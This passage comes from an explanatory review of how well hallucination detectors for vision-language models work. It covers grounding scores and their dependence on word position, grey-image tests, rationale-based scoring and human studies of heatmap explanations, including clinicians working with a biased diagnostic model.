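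The averages also don't show how much a score can depend on the VLM. Contextual Lens had an AUROC of 0.867 on InstructBLIP but 0.539 on Gemma 4, barely better than guessing. A developer therefore can't assume a grounding score tested on one VLM will work on another.

### Testing what the attention scores depend on

On LLaVA-1.5-13B, every grounding score except Internal Confidence correlated strongly with word position (0.70 or more). Even a score that detected hallucinations perfectly would tend to be higher for later words, so this doesn't prove that the scores depend on position. Chen and colleagues therefore edited the captions and recomputed the scores.

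They took objects mentioned in the fifth sentence of a caption or later and deleted all the earlier sentences. This moves the object towards the start of the caption, but also removes the information in those sentences. In a second version, they replaced each earlier sentence with one of similar length that could describe almost any picture, such as a remark about its balanced composition. This removes most of the information but keeps the object in roughly the same position. Comparing the two versions isolates the effect of position.

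For example, if deleting the sentences lowers a word's suspicion score by 1.0 and replacing them lowers it by 0.3, position accounts for 70% of the drop. By this measure, position accounted for about 98% of the drop in PAS, 93% in SVAR, 67% in GLSim and 20% in Contextual Lens. NLL rose instead, since a word often becomes less probable without the preceding text. On the newer VLMs in the study, the grounding scores depended less directly on position, although SVAR and PAS still tended to vary with it.

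A score could vary with position and still use the image, so the next test replaced each photograph with a plain grey one and kept the captions and labels the same. A score that relies on the image should then no longer separate real objects from hallucinated ones. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, detection performance fell to chance or below for NLL, entropy and Internal Confidence, fell to just above chance for Contextual Lens and GLSim, and hardly changed for SVAR and PAS.

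The result for SVAR is the most surprising, because SVAR measures attention to the image. But a VLM can give image patches a lot of attention whether or not they show anything relevant. Among the newer VLMs, the exceptions were SVAR on Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 and PAS on InternVL2, which all got worse without the photograph. On Qwen3.5-9B, a later model than Qwen3-VL, SVAR again depended less on the image.

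Chen and colleagues also told the VLMs to describe the smallest and least obvious things in the picture first, reversing the usual order. A blind user might reasonably ask for this, since small objects are the easiest to miss. With this prompt, LLaVA-1.5-13B hallucinated much earlier in its captions. On objects that appeared in both the original and the new captions, SVAR and PAS fell almost to chance, and word position did no better than NLL and entropy. Internal Confidence, Contextual Lens and GLSim outperformed both attention scores. The loss in performance was smaller on the three newer VLMs.

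Given these results, SVAR and PAS are poor choices when users can change the prompt. A developer who tested them only on ordinary captions would see some of the highest AUROCs in the comparison and miss the problem.

### Language-based and image-sensitive hallucinations

The grey image can also help identify where a hallucination came from. Chen and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5-13B a grey image and the caption up to the hallucinated word. If the model still predicted the same word, they counted the hallucination as language-based, because the text was enough to produce it. They counted the rest as image-sensitive.

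On language-based hallucinations, every grounding score beat both NLL and entropy, by 0.12 to 0.24 AUPR. These are the hallucinations NLL is most likely to miss, because a word counts as one only if the model would choose it without the photograph, and such words usually have a high probability with the photograph too. However, word position could also beat NLL and entropy here, so some of these hallucinations can be found without visual evidence.

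On image-sensitive hallucinations, NLL and entropy matched the best grounding score and beat some of the others by up to 0.11 AUPR. On Qwen3-VL and InternVL2, they beat all five grounding scores. If a dark coat on a chair looks like a cat and the VLM writes "cat", the word's vector may closely match the patches that show the coat, and the logit lens may decode "cat" from those patches. A grounding score then wrongly indicates that the word is grounded, because it uses the same misleading representation that caused the error. But the preceding text doesn't particularly suggest a cat, so the model may be less certain of the word, and NLL and entropy can reflect this.

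A plain grey image is unlike anything in the VLM's training data, so some language-based hallucinations may disappear when the VLM is given one and be wrongly placed in the image-sensitive group. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that better sorting would only widen the difference between the two groups.

### Combining the scores

Since the scores detect different hallucinations, a combination could do better than any one of them. Chen and colleagues trained logistic regressions on captions of another 5,000 COCO photographs, starting with word position and adding the other scores in groups. The results for LLaVA-1.5-13B were:

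| Scores in the detector | AUPR |
|---|---|
| Word position | 0.51 |
| + SVAR and PAS | 0.53 |
| + Contextual Lens and GLSim | 0.61 |
| + Internal Confidence | 0.66 |
| + NLL and entropy | 0.71 |

The full detector had an AUROC of 0.89, up from 0.83 for position alone. SVAR and PAS contributed almost nothing beyond position. NLL and entropy, the two weakest scores on their own, raised AUPR by 0.05 when added to a detector that had every grounding score. They take little compute because they need only the model's output probabilities.

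The size of each gain depends on the order in which the scores were added. NLL and entropy were added last, so their gains reflect only information that no other score had supplied. Position was added first, so its gain includes everything it shares with SVAR and PAS. The order also leaves out a baseline that combines position with only NLL and entropy, so we can't tell how much a developer would lose by using only information available outside the model.

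The gains varied between VLMs. NLL and entropy helped most on the two LLaVA models and less on the others. On Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, SVAR and PAS improved considerably on position. On the still newer Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5, adding Internal Confidence, NLL and entropy to a detector that already used the other scores helped little. A developer would need labelled captions from a given VLM to know which scores are worth combining for it.

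### Do newer methods control for position?

Several other papers from 2026 report grounding scores that beat earlier ones. The three below do not use word position alone as a baseline, so part of their advantage on captions may come from position.

*Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (Song, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measures how widely attention is spread over different kinds of things in the image. A separate segmentation model divides the image into regions such as "sofa" and "floor". The method then adds up the attention within each type of region, computes the entropy of the totals, and divides by the highest possible entropy. Grouping the patches matters because a large sofa covers many of them, and attention spread over the whole sofa would look scattered if each patch were treated separately.

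The final score is M × (1 − S), where M is the total attention to the image and S is the scaled entropy. Suppose M is 0.4 and there are four types of region. If 85% of the image attention falls on the sofa and 5% on each of the others, S is 0.42 and the score is 0.23. If the attention is spread evenly, S is 1 and the score is 0, the value most suggestive of a hallucination.

On 1,000 COCO photographs, this score had an AUROC of 0.766 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, against 0.749 for the best baseline, a measure of attention to the image from the same work as SVAR. The gain on LLaVA-1.5-13B was also small, at 0.010. Quantities like M tend to fall as a caption gets longer, and in Chen and colleagues' tests, position in the caption alone had an AUROC of 0.834 on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The two studies used different images and settings, so the figures are not directly comparable, but position might well have had the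 highest AUROC in Song and colleagues' test too.

*Beyond the Global Scores* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures at every layer. The first is lower when more of the attention falls in compact areas. To find these areas, the method keeps the 10% of patches with the most attention, joins neighbouring ones, and discards very small groups, because VLMs often give a lot of attention to a few irrelevant patches. The measure is (1 − m) × h, where m is the share of attention in the remaining groups and h is the scaled entropy of the attention outside the top 10%. The second is the average similarity between the word's vector and those of the patches that match it best.

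A classifier trained on both measures had AUROCs of 0.88, 0.94 and 0.94 on captions from three VLMs. The strongest baseline, from the paper that introduced Internal Confidence, had 0.85, 0.89 and 0.89. The comparison with SVAR is less certain, because its AUROC on LLaVA-1.5 is 0.75 in one of the paper's tests and 0.85 in another. The classifier may also have learned word position indirectly. It receives dozens of numbers about attention at different layers, and some combination of them may indicate how far into the caption a word is.

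Yes/no questions partly control for the effect of position. The benchmark POPE asks whether an object is in the photograph, and the answer comes straight after the question, so a detector can't use the answer's position to predict whether it is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 0.75 on POPE with LLaVA-1.5-7B, well below the 0.88 on captions. The drop may have causes other than position, such as the small number of wrong answers (217 out of 3,556).

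### Covering the evidence

Wen and colleagues' detector, CADMP, tests whether a word depends on the part of the image to which the model attended. It works as follows:

1. For each pair of neighbouring layers, measure how much the word's attention moves from some image patches to others.
2. Find the largest change and take the attention map from the layer just before it.
3. Cover the 30% of the image with the most attention in grey.
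4. Run the VLM on the covered image with the same preceding text, and record the new probability of the word.
5. Give the changes in attention and both probabilities, along with their difference, to a small neural network trained on labelled examples.

If covering a region of the image lowers the probability of "fork" from 0.80 to 0.20, the word probably depended on that region. If the probability only falls to 0.75, the word may have come from the text. The table compares the AUROC of CADMP with that of entropy and SVAR, on captions of COCO photographs and on POPE's yes/no questions.

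| VLM and task | Entropy | SVAR | CADMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, captions | 0.726 | 0.809 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, captions | 0.654 | 0.742 | 0.826 |
| InternVL-2.5-4B, captions | 0.624 | 0.825 | 0.871 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, yes/no | 0.811 | 0.702 | 0.814 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, yes/no | 0.808 | 0.701 | 0.825 |
| InternVL-2.5-4B, yes/no | 0.832 | 0.625 | 0.811 |

CADMP beats entropy by between 0.15 and 0.25 on captions, but the two are almost equal on yes/no questions. SVAR is clearly better than entropy on captions and clearly worse on yes/no questions. We would expect this if much of the advantage on captions came from position, but it isn't proof, because yes/no questions differ from captions in other ways. For instance, the question already names the object, and "no" is an available answer.

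CADMP did outperform entropy on other questions. Its AUROC was higher on Pascal VOC photographs, by 0.09 for LLaVA and by 0.01 and 0.03 for the other two VLMs. On the AMBER benchmark's questions about how objects relate to each other, it scored 0.731 with Qwen2.5-VL, while entropy scored 0.554. Some of this advantage depended on suitable training data. When the detector was trained on POPE and tested on AMBER, its score on relations (0.664) was still higher than entropy's, but its score on objects was well below entropy's (0.732 compared with 0.869).

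Covering the image helped little. On captions, the probabilities before and after covering it gave AUROCs of 0.728, 0.661 and 0.578 for the three VLMs, close to those of entropy. Changes in attention alone gave 0.857, 0.803 and 0.863, and adding the probabilities raised these AUROCs by at most 0.023.

Real objects can also be predictable from the text. If there is a fork beside the knife, the probability of "fork" may stay high after the software covers the fork, and the detector may wrongly treat the word as a hallucination. The coat that looks like a cat causes the opposite mistake, because covering the coat makes "cat" much less probable and the word then seems well supported by the image. The test measures only whether the word depends on a region, and a word can depend on a region that doesn't show the object.

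Each object word also needs its own covered image and another run of the VLM, so a caption with eight objects would need eight extra runs. Most grounding scores avoid these extra runs by using numbers the VLM has already computed.

### Asking a second model

A separate model can check the caption without using the first model's internal numbers. An object detector that accepts text can search the photograph for a fork and flag the word "fork" if it finds none. A second VLM can answer whether there is a fork, or score each word of the caption.

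A separate model's errors don't come from the VLM, but that doesn't necessarily make it better at detecting hallucinations. Nguyen and colleagues tested HalLoc, which trains a small image-and-text model to label each word as real or hallucinated. On captions from LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL-2.5, HalLoc had AUROCs of 0.76, 0.80 and 0.87, while the baseline that reads object names from the VLM's own patches had 0.85, 0.89 and 0.89. HalLoc was a competing method in this test, and a larger verifier might do better.

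Chen and colleagues used one VLM to score another's captions with Contextual Lens and GLSim. The results depended mainly on which VLM did the scoring. Contextual Lens worked worst when Gemma 4 did the scoring, and GLSim worked worst when Qwen3-VL did, whichever VLM had written the caption. This suggests that a developer could choose a second VLM whose internal representations work well for checking captions, even if it writes worse captions itself.

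The extra time and memory needed depend on the type of verifier. Song and colleagues ran a segmentation model once per image. Generating text took 1.20 times as long as normal, or 1.12 times with a smaller version of the model, and peak memory rose from 21.4 to 23.1 gigabytes. Their system also adjusted the VLM's attention to reduce hallucinations, and this adjustment alone added about 5% to the generation time. An object detector of similar size might need about the same time and memory. A second VLM needs much more memory, and asking it about each object separately multiplies the number of runs.

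How much a verifier helps depends on whether its errors are independent of the captioning model's. Suppose captions mention 100 objects, 20 of them hallucinated, and the verifier confirms 90% of the real ones. Suppose also that in earlier tests it wrongly confirmed 10% of randomly chosen absent objects. At that rate, 72 real objects and 2 hallucinations remain, and the error rate falls from 20% to under 3%. But hallucinated objects aren't a random sample of absent ones. If most of them are things in the image mistaken for similar-looking objects, the verifier may confirm half of them. Then 10 hallucinations remain alongside the 72 real objects, and the error rate is 12%.

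Poor images and similar vision components are common causes of shared errors. A dark photograph hides the same details from every model. LLaVA-1.5 and the version of HalLoc that Nguyen and colleagues tested both use CLIP to process images, so they may confuse some of the same pairs of objects. Two VLMs can also both learn to associate forks with knives, since they were trained on similar text and photographs.

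Giving the verifier the caption makes this last problem worse. A second VLM given the text "a knife and a" will also assign "fork" a high probability. Asking about the fork separately avoids this, but the knife in the photograph can still make a fork seem likely, as in the tests in *When Prompts Override Vision*.

The test labels can also hide errors that the labeler and the verifier share. Nguyen and colleagues used GPT-4o to label hallucinations, guided by human captions and a list of the objects present. If someone then tested GPT-4o as a verifier on those labels, any mistake it made both times would count as correct.

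An object detector doesn't use the caption, so it should be most useful for catching hallucinations that come from the text, which NLL and entropy tend to miss. It is more likely to make the same error as the VLM when the image itself is misleading, such as when a coat looks like a cat. Entropy performed better on these image-sensitive hallucinations, so a developer who adds an object detector has good reason to keep the entropy score too.

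## Can a model's written reasons show that its answer is wrong?

A VLM can generate a written explanation of its answer, called a rationale, which usually includes details that someone can check against the image. In an example from *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), a VLM was given a photograph taken in the afternoon and answered that it was noon. Its rationale mentioned a clock on a building and shadows suggesting that the sun was at its peak. A reader who can't see the photograph might find this convincing. A second model with access to the photograph could show that the shadows don't fit, which would be a reason to distrust the answer.

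### Reasons written before the answer and after it

Developers can obtain rationales from a VLM in two ways. In chain of thought, the VLM reasons first and then answers, so the answer's probabilities depend on the rationale. Alternatively, developers can ask for the answer alone, then give it back to the VLM and ask for the reasoning behind it.

A rationale written after the answer can't have influenced it. The VLM generates text that is probable given the image, the question and the answer "noon", and text about noon is likely to mention a high sun whatever the photograph shows. Nothing in the procedure guarantees that the rationale reflects the model's own line of thought, although He and colleagues suggest that separating the two steps ensures this.

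A rationale written before the answer can influence it, but the answer may also not depend on the rationale, or the rationale may be fitted to an answer the VLM was already likely to give. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, asked four small VLMs whether an image persuasively conveys a message, such as "Make coffee at home". The VLMs gave their reasons first and then answered yes or no. The answer did not follow from the reasons about 16% of the time for two of the VLMs, and 3% to 4% of the time for the other two. Asking for reasons first also lowered the accuracy of three of the four VLMs, in one case from 65% to 57%, so a check that requires a rationale can itself cause errors.

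Lee and colleagues also tested whether the VLM's answer depended on the evidence in its rationale. They used software to edit each image to weaken that evidence, then recorded whether the original answer became less probable. Its probability fell in 75% of cases on average, compared with 53% to 54% for random or irrelevant edits. The rationales therefore contain some information about what drove the answer, but they are far from a reliable record of it. Some of the shortfall comes from the editing software. When people checked a sample of edited images, they judged that the edits had the intended effect on persuasiveness in only about 75% of them.

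Training can make rationales more accurate without making them more faithful. When the team trained the VLMs on reasons written by larger models, the share of rationales that matched the image rose from 61.5% to 79.3%, but the share of answers that became less probable after the edits fell from 75.1% to 65.7%. The explanations improved more than the reasoning behind the answers, as with the networks that Dembinsky and colleagues trained to produce plausible heatmaps.

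### Turning a rationale into a score

He and colleagues score a rationale on two qualities. Visual Fidelity measures whether its claims about the image are true, and Contrastiveness measures whether it supports the chosen answer over the alternatives. The check works as follows:

1. A language model turns the rationale into yes/no questions about visible details, worded so that "yes" confirms the detail.
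2. A verifier, which is a VLM with access to the image, answers each question. Visual Fidelity is the share of "yes" answers.
3. A language model hides every mention of the possible answers in the rationale and turns each possible answer into a statement, such as "The photo was taken at noon."
4. An entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another, estimates the probability that the rationale implies each statement.
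5. Contrastiveness is the probability for the chosen answer divided by the sum of the probabilities for all the answers.
6. The software combines the two scores by taking their average, their minimum or their product.

In symbols, if Pⱼ is the probability that the rationale implies answer j, and the VLM chose answer 0, then

Contrastiveness = P₀ / Σ Pⱼ

For the photograph with the clock, the verifier confirmed half of the details, so Visual Fidelity was 0.50. The rationale implied "noon" with a probability of 0.98 and "afternoon" with a probability of 0.72, and gave almost no support to the other two options. Contrastiveness was therefore about 0.57, and the product of the two was 0.29. The rationale mentioned the clock but not the time it showed, which would have ruled out one of the two answers.

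Visual Fidelity is a coarse measure. A test on 100 rationales produced 210 questions, or about two per rationale, which means many scores must be 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier answered 95% of these questions correctly. At that rate, a rationale with two true claims would lose points about 10% of the time. Every claim also counts equally, so a mistake about the background lowers the score as much as a mistake about the shadows.

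Contrastiveness doesn't use the image, so a rationale full of invented details can get a perfect score. It also measures only how strongly the rationale supports the answer relative to the alternatives. In one example about icing on cupcakes, a similar entailment test gave a probability of 0.39 that the rationale implied the answer, but contrastiveness was 0.996 because the rationale supported the alternatives (butter, mayonnaise and ice cream) even less.

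The score also requires a list of rival answers. For questions without one, He and colleagues gave GPT-4o the correct answer and had it write three wrong ones. This can't be done in practice, because the check is meant to work when the correct answer is unknown.

### How well do the scores track correctness?

He and colleagues tested the scores on three VLMs' answers to 500 questions from each of three datasets. A-OKVQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday photographs, VizWiz has questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, and MMMU-Pro has harder multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. The VLMs wrote their reasons after the answer on A-OKVQA and VizWiz, and before it on MMMU-Pro.

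The table gives the average score for correct answers minus the average score for wrong ones. Simulatability is an older score that measures only whether the rationale implies the chosen answer.

| Score | A-OKVQA | VizWiz | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | 0.150 | 0.039 | 0.111 |
| Visual Fidelity | 0.115 | 0.102 | 0.099 |
| Contrastiveness | 0.258 | −0.001 | 0.101 |
| Product of the last two | 0.301 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

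The product works best on the two multiple-choice datasets. But these differences are not AUROCs, so a larger one doesn't always mean a better ranking. If every correct answer scored 0.51 and every wrong one 0.49, the difference would be only 0.02, but the score would separate them perfectly.

Faulty labels explain part of the poor result on VizWiz. For a photograph of skyscrapers, GPT-4o answered "downtown Toronto" and cited a bank's logo on one of the buildings. This was marked wrong because the accepted answers in the dataset were phrases like "tall buildings". For each VLM, an expert examined 20 answers that had been marked wrong but had a Visual Fidelity above 0.9. Twelve of GPT-4o's were valid, as were five of Qwen2.5-VL's and three of LLaVA-1.5's. The other 17 LLaVA-1.5 answers were wrong, even though the verifier had confirmed almost everything in the reasons given for them.

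He and colleagues compared the scores with confidence for only one VLM, LLaVA-1.5-7B. They measured confidence as the probability of the answer's first token. For the "self-grading" row, they asked LLaVA whether its proposed answer was correct and measured the probability of "true".

| Score | Difference, A-OKVQA | Difference, MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.252 | 0.055 |
| Self-grading | 0.032 | −0.001 |
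| Visual Fidelity | 0.181 | 0.169 |
| Contrastiveness | 0.243 | 0.047 |
| Product | 0.320 | 0.090 |

Confidence did nearly as well as the product on the easier dataset and was much better calibrated. Its average gap between score and accuracy was 0.046, compared with 0.164 for the product. On MMMU-Pro, Visual Fidelity did clearly better than confidence. But LLaVA wrote its rationale before its answer on this dataset, so the first-token probability measures confidence in the answer given that rationale. If the rationale ends in "so it must be B", the letter B will be very probable even when the reasoning is bad. A fairer baseline would sample several rationales and measure how often they lead to the same answer.

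He and colleagues conclude that confidence and explanation quality are distinct signals. The comparison doesn't establish this, because it doesn't test whether the rationale scores still separate right answers from wrong ones among answers with the same confidence.

The comparison also lacks a baseline that uses GPT-4o directly. GPT-4o, which verified LLaVA's claims, answered 91.0% of the A-OKVQA questions correctly, compared with LLaVA's 69.6%. A developer could ask GPT-4o the original questions and flag every LLaVA answer that differed. Because LLaVA was wrong on 30.4% of the questions and GPT-4o on only 9.0%, LLaVA was wrong and GPT-4o was right on at least 21.4%. This check would therefore have caught at least 70% of LLaVA's errors and flagged at most 13% of its correct answers. A developer who can use GPT-4o to check the reasons should first test whether the reasons add anything to GPT-4o's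 own answers.

### When a model checks its own reasons

He and colleagues also replaced GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the verifier. Both models had also written rationales, so in some cases a model checked its own claims. The table gives the difference in average Visual Fidelity between correct and wrong answers.

| Author of the rationale | Dataset | GPT-4o verifies | Qwen verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
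| Qwen | A-OKVQA | 0.080 | 0.131 (own reasons) |
| Qwen | VizWiz | 0.042 | 0.092 (own reasons) |
| GPT-4o | A-OKVQA | 0.085 (own reasons) | 0.156 |
| GPT-4o | VizWiz | 0.024 (own reasons) | 0.104 |

Qwen's checks gave the larger difference in every row, whether it was checking its own reasons or GPT-4o's. Which model did the checking therefore mattered more here than whether that model had also written the reasons. This is encouraging for self-checking, but the comparison covers only two models.

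A self-check should work better on false claims that came from the text than on misreadings of the image. If the VLM mentioned a high sun because that often goes with "noon", a separate question about the shadows may make it use the photograph and correct itself. But if it misread the shadows, it will probably misread them again. As with caption checking, the verifier should not see the text it is checking.

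LLaVA's self-grading result suggests that asking a model the general question of whether its answer is correct can be nearly useless. Asking about individual details may work better, but the study didn't have LLaVA verify its own details, so it didn't compare the two approaches directly.

### True reasons for wrong answers, and false reasons for right ones

A false visual claim in a model's rationale can be evidence that its answer is wrong, even if most answers with such claims are right. Suppose a VLM gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and its rationale contains a false claim for 10 of the wrong answers and 16 of the right ones. Then 38% of the answers with a false claim are wrong, nearly three times the 14% rate among the rest.

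Lee and colleagues give an example of each mismatch. For the message "Make coffee at home", a VLM correctly noted that the image showed a kitchen with a coffee machine, and concluded that the image was persuasive, though human raters had found it unpersuasive. The presence of a coffee machine doesn't make an image persuasive. For the message "Prepare for national emergencies", another VLM described a first-aid kit as a gift box. It still answered correctly that the image was unpersuasive, because the rest of the scene had little to do with national emergencies.

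The study's overall rates show that such mismatches are common. The table covers two VLMs that the team trained with rewards for correct answers. The test had roughly equal numbers of persuasive and unpersuasive images.

| VLM | Correct answers | Rationales that match the image | Minimum mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.8% | 86.8% | 16.0% wrong, with a matching rationale |
| Gemma-3-4B | 71.5% | 53.9% | 17.6% right, with a rationale that doesn't match |

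The last column gives minimums calculated from the other two. If 86.8% of Qwen's rationales matched the image and 70.8% of its answers were correct, at least 16.0% of its answers were wrong despite a matching rationale. The true figures could be much higher.

Checking whether the reasons support the answer would not have caught many errors either. After training on written reasons, the four VLMs gave answers that followed from their reasons 99.1% of the time on average, but only about 75% of the answers were correct, so nearly all the wrong answers had reasons that supported them.

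Persuasiveness is partly a matter of taste, so some answers counted as wrong may be reasonable disagreements, even though the team kept only images on which at least 75% of the raters' votes agreed. The rates also depend on an automated judge, GPT-6 Astra, which replaced GPT-5 because GPT-5 agreed poorly with people. In a separate test on 300 rationales, people accepted 238 of the 247 that GPT-6 Astra accepted, but also 33 of the 53 that it rejected. So a rationale that GPT-6 Astra accepts is very likely to match the image, but most of its rejections are mistaken.

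*VIGOR* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) studies a related mismatch between the words a VLM processes and the image regions it attends to. The paper calls this internal attention a "rationale", although it isn't written text. The benchmark has 1,000 images with outlines of the evidence for concepts such as colours, materials, objects and actions. The team gave 26 VLMs the same images and accurate captions, and recorded where each model's attention went at each concept word.

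In the best VLM, the most-attended point fell inside the right outline 38.7% of the time, compared with 5.7% for random maps. A correct word is therefore weak evidence that the model attended to the right place. However, the VLMs didn't write these captions, and attention may not show what a model would use if it wrote the words itself.

Across 16 vision-language models, those with better-placed attention tended to score higher on hallucination benchmarks (correlation 0.70). This could help someone choose between models, but it doesn't show that misplaced attention can identify a single model's wrong answers.

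### Showing the scores to people

He and colleagues also tested whether their scores help people who can't see the image. For each dataset and way of presenting the scores, 30 participants judged 100 of LLaVA's answers, half of them wrong. Each participant saw ten questions with the answers and rationales, and could choose "unsure". The accuracy figures below exclude unsure responses.

| Shown with the rationale, A-OKVQA | Accuracy of people's judgements | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
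|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.1% | 60.7% | 14.0% |
| A random score | 59.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% |
| Visual Fidelity, as a number | 62.9% | 58.7% | 10.0% |
| Which details the verifier confirmed | 68.6% | 45.3% | 11.3% |
| Product of the two scores | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% |

The product raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points. The random score made people more suspicious of all answers, so they accepted fewer wrong ones but rejected more right ones. The product reduced both kinds of mistake, so it must have given people useful information. Listing which details the verifier had and hadn't confirmed worked almost as well as the product, and much better than giving the same information as a number. Even with the product, people accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

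Participants never saw LLaVA's own confidence, which separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the product did on this dataset. We therefore can't tell whether a score based on the reasons helped people more than any decent confidence score would have. He and colleagues also drew 50 random sets of 100 questions and used the set on which their scores were best calibrated, which may have made the scores look slightly more useful than they are.

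In a second study, participants saw the answer first, then the rationale and finally a score. When they had seen only the answer to an A-OKVQA question, they were unsure 63% to 86% of the time, depending on the group. After they read the rationale, this fell to between 17% and 38%, but the accuracy of the judgements they did make rose in some groups and fell in others.

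## Do explanations help people notice a model's errors?

Many systems show a heatmap beside each prediction and rely on a person to notice when it highlights the wrong evidence. A doctor knows much more about an X-ray than an enrichment score can capture, and could see that a heatmap highlights the wrong part of the lung even when the highlighted area is inside the chest. People may therefore be able to use these heatmaps even though automated checks of them did poorly.

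Explanations can help a person catch errors only if the explanations for wrong predictions look different from those for right ones, and the person notices the difference and acts on it. The person must also reject wrong predictions more often than right ones. Someone who becomes suspicious of every prediction will catch more errors but will reject correct predictions at the same rate as wrong ones.

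### Do people believe wrong predictions less?

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 online participants each. In one task, participants saw a photograph with one prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was correct. Many of the photographs showed birds that few people can identify, and the researchers left out the species names, so participants had to rely on the explanation.

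The table shows the results for birds. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches, so its heatmap is an exact record of that evidence. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the photograph to small pieces of training images, called prototypes.

| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet heatmap | 75.6% | 57.6% |
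| ProtoPNet prototypes | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree prototypes | 66.0% | 62.8% |

Participants believed most wrong predictions whichever explanation they saw. With Grad-CAM, they could barely tell correct predictions from wrong ones. If a network were right 80% of the time and people accepted its predictions at the rates seen with Grad-CAM, 18.8% of the accepted predictions would be wrong, compared with 20% of all predictions. People would also reject more than a quarter of the correct predictions.

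In a second task, participants saw four heatmaps of the same photograph, each for a different class, and had to pick the correct class. With Grad-CAM, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the network was right and 26.4% when it was wrong (chance was 25%). When asked instead which class the network had predicted, they answered correctly for 53.6% of its wrong predictions. The maps seem to help people see which class the network favours rather than whether it is correct.

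People may miss a model's errors partly because the explanations give them little to notice. In the X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, the maps were similarly concentrated for right and wrong flags.

Hiding the class names isolates the explanation's contribution, but it makes the task harder than real use, where readers see the label and often know the subject. *HIVE* also has no group without explanations. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the study hid the numbers showing how strongly each prototype matched, so the prototype results may be too pessimistic.

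People still value explanations. Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to choose it, and the average answers ranged from 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses to 10.9 for high-risk ones. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* named the heatmap and the confidence level as the most essential displays, and one said that the heatmap boosted his confidence. Boosting confidence is useful only if the heatmap does it more for correct predictions than for incorrect ones.

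### What does an explanation add to a displayed confidence?

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people to accept or reject a classifier's labels. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some saw nothing else, and the others also saw one of four additions:

- **Grad-CAM**, the usual heatmap.
- **Extremal Perturbation**, a heatmap of the pixels that best preserve the predicted class's score when the rest are removed.
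- **A map of the most prominent object**, produced by a separate program that doesn't use the classifier at all.
- **Nearest examples**, the three training images of the predicted class that most resemble the photograph in the classifier's internal features.

The table gives the average share of correct judgements.

| Shown in addition to confidence | Everyday objects and animals (ImageNet) | Dog breeds |
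|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Nearest examples | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, participants shown nearest examples did significantly better than those shown Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, participants shown nearest examples or Extremal Perturbation did significantly worse than those shown confidence alone. The classifier had mislabelled two-thirds of the images in the study, half of them because the researchers had altered the pixels to fool it. Someone who rejected every label would therefore have scored about 67%, higher than any group scored on the dogs, though participants had no way of knowing this.

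To estimate results in ordinary use, Nguyen and colleagues dropped the altered images and reweighted the rest to match the original datasets. Heatmaps did better by this measure. On ImageNet, people who saw only the confidence display judged 84.8% of labels correctly, and heatmaps raised this to as much as 88.8%. But the map of the most prominent object gave a similar benefit. Since that map contains no information about the classifier, its benefit can't come from showing people what the classifier used. Both kinds of map may have made people look at the object more carefully.

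The researchers also tested an automatic rule that accepted a label whenever the model's confidence in it exceeded a fixed cut-off. People did better than the rule on ImageNet, where it was right 80.8% of the time. On dog breeds, the rule was right 81.1% of the time, and people shown confidence alone or any of the heatmaps did worse. Only people shown nearest examples did better, at 82.9%.

Nearest examples let people compare a photograph directly with images of the predicted class. When the classifier labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", the examples showed lorikeets, and the bird in the photograph plainly lacked their blue and orange pattern. A heatmap would have highlighted the bird whether the label was right or wrong. The comparison fails when classes look alike, as with some dog breeds, because the three examples of the wrong breed also resemble the dog in the photograph. On altered dog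 photographs, confidence alone worked best, and every explanation the researchers compared it with tended to make people accept wrong labels.

Eleven machine-learning researchers took the same test, and those shown nearest examples did better than those shown Grad-CAM (76.7% against 68.0%). The groups had only six and five members, and no expert group saw the model's confidence alone.

### Clinicians and a biased model

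Clinicians have medical knowledge that online participants lack, so they should have a better chance of noticing bad evidence. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomized study published in *JAMA* in 2023. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital clinicians decided whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Half saw only the model's ratings, and half also saw a heatmap on the chest X-ray. In three of the six cases with AI help, the model was deliberately biased, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

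Some of these biases were blatant. One model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted low bone density, which is common at that age but does not indicate pneumonia. Because the explanation looked different from a sound one, this was a favourable test for heatmaps.

Clinicians were right about 73% of the time on their own. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without a heatmap and by 4.4 with one. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points, a difference that Healthcare Dive reports was not statistically significant. Heatmaps may still help slightly, but clinicians who saw them with a biased model were about 9 points less accurate than clinicians without AI.

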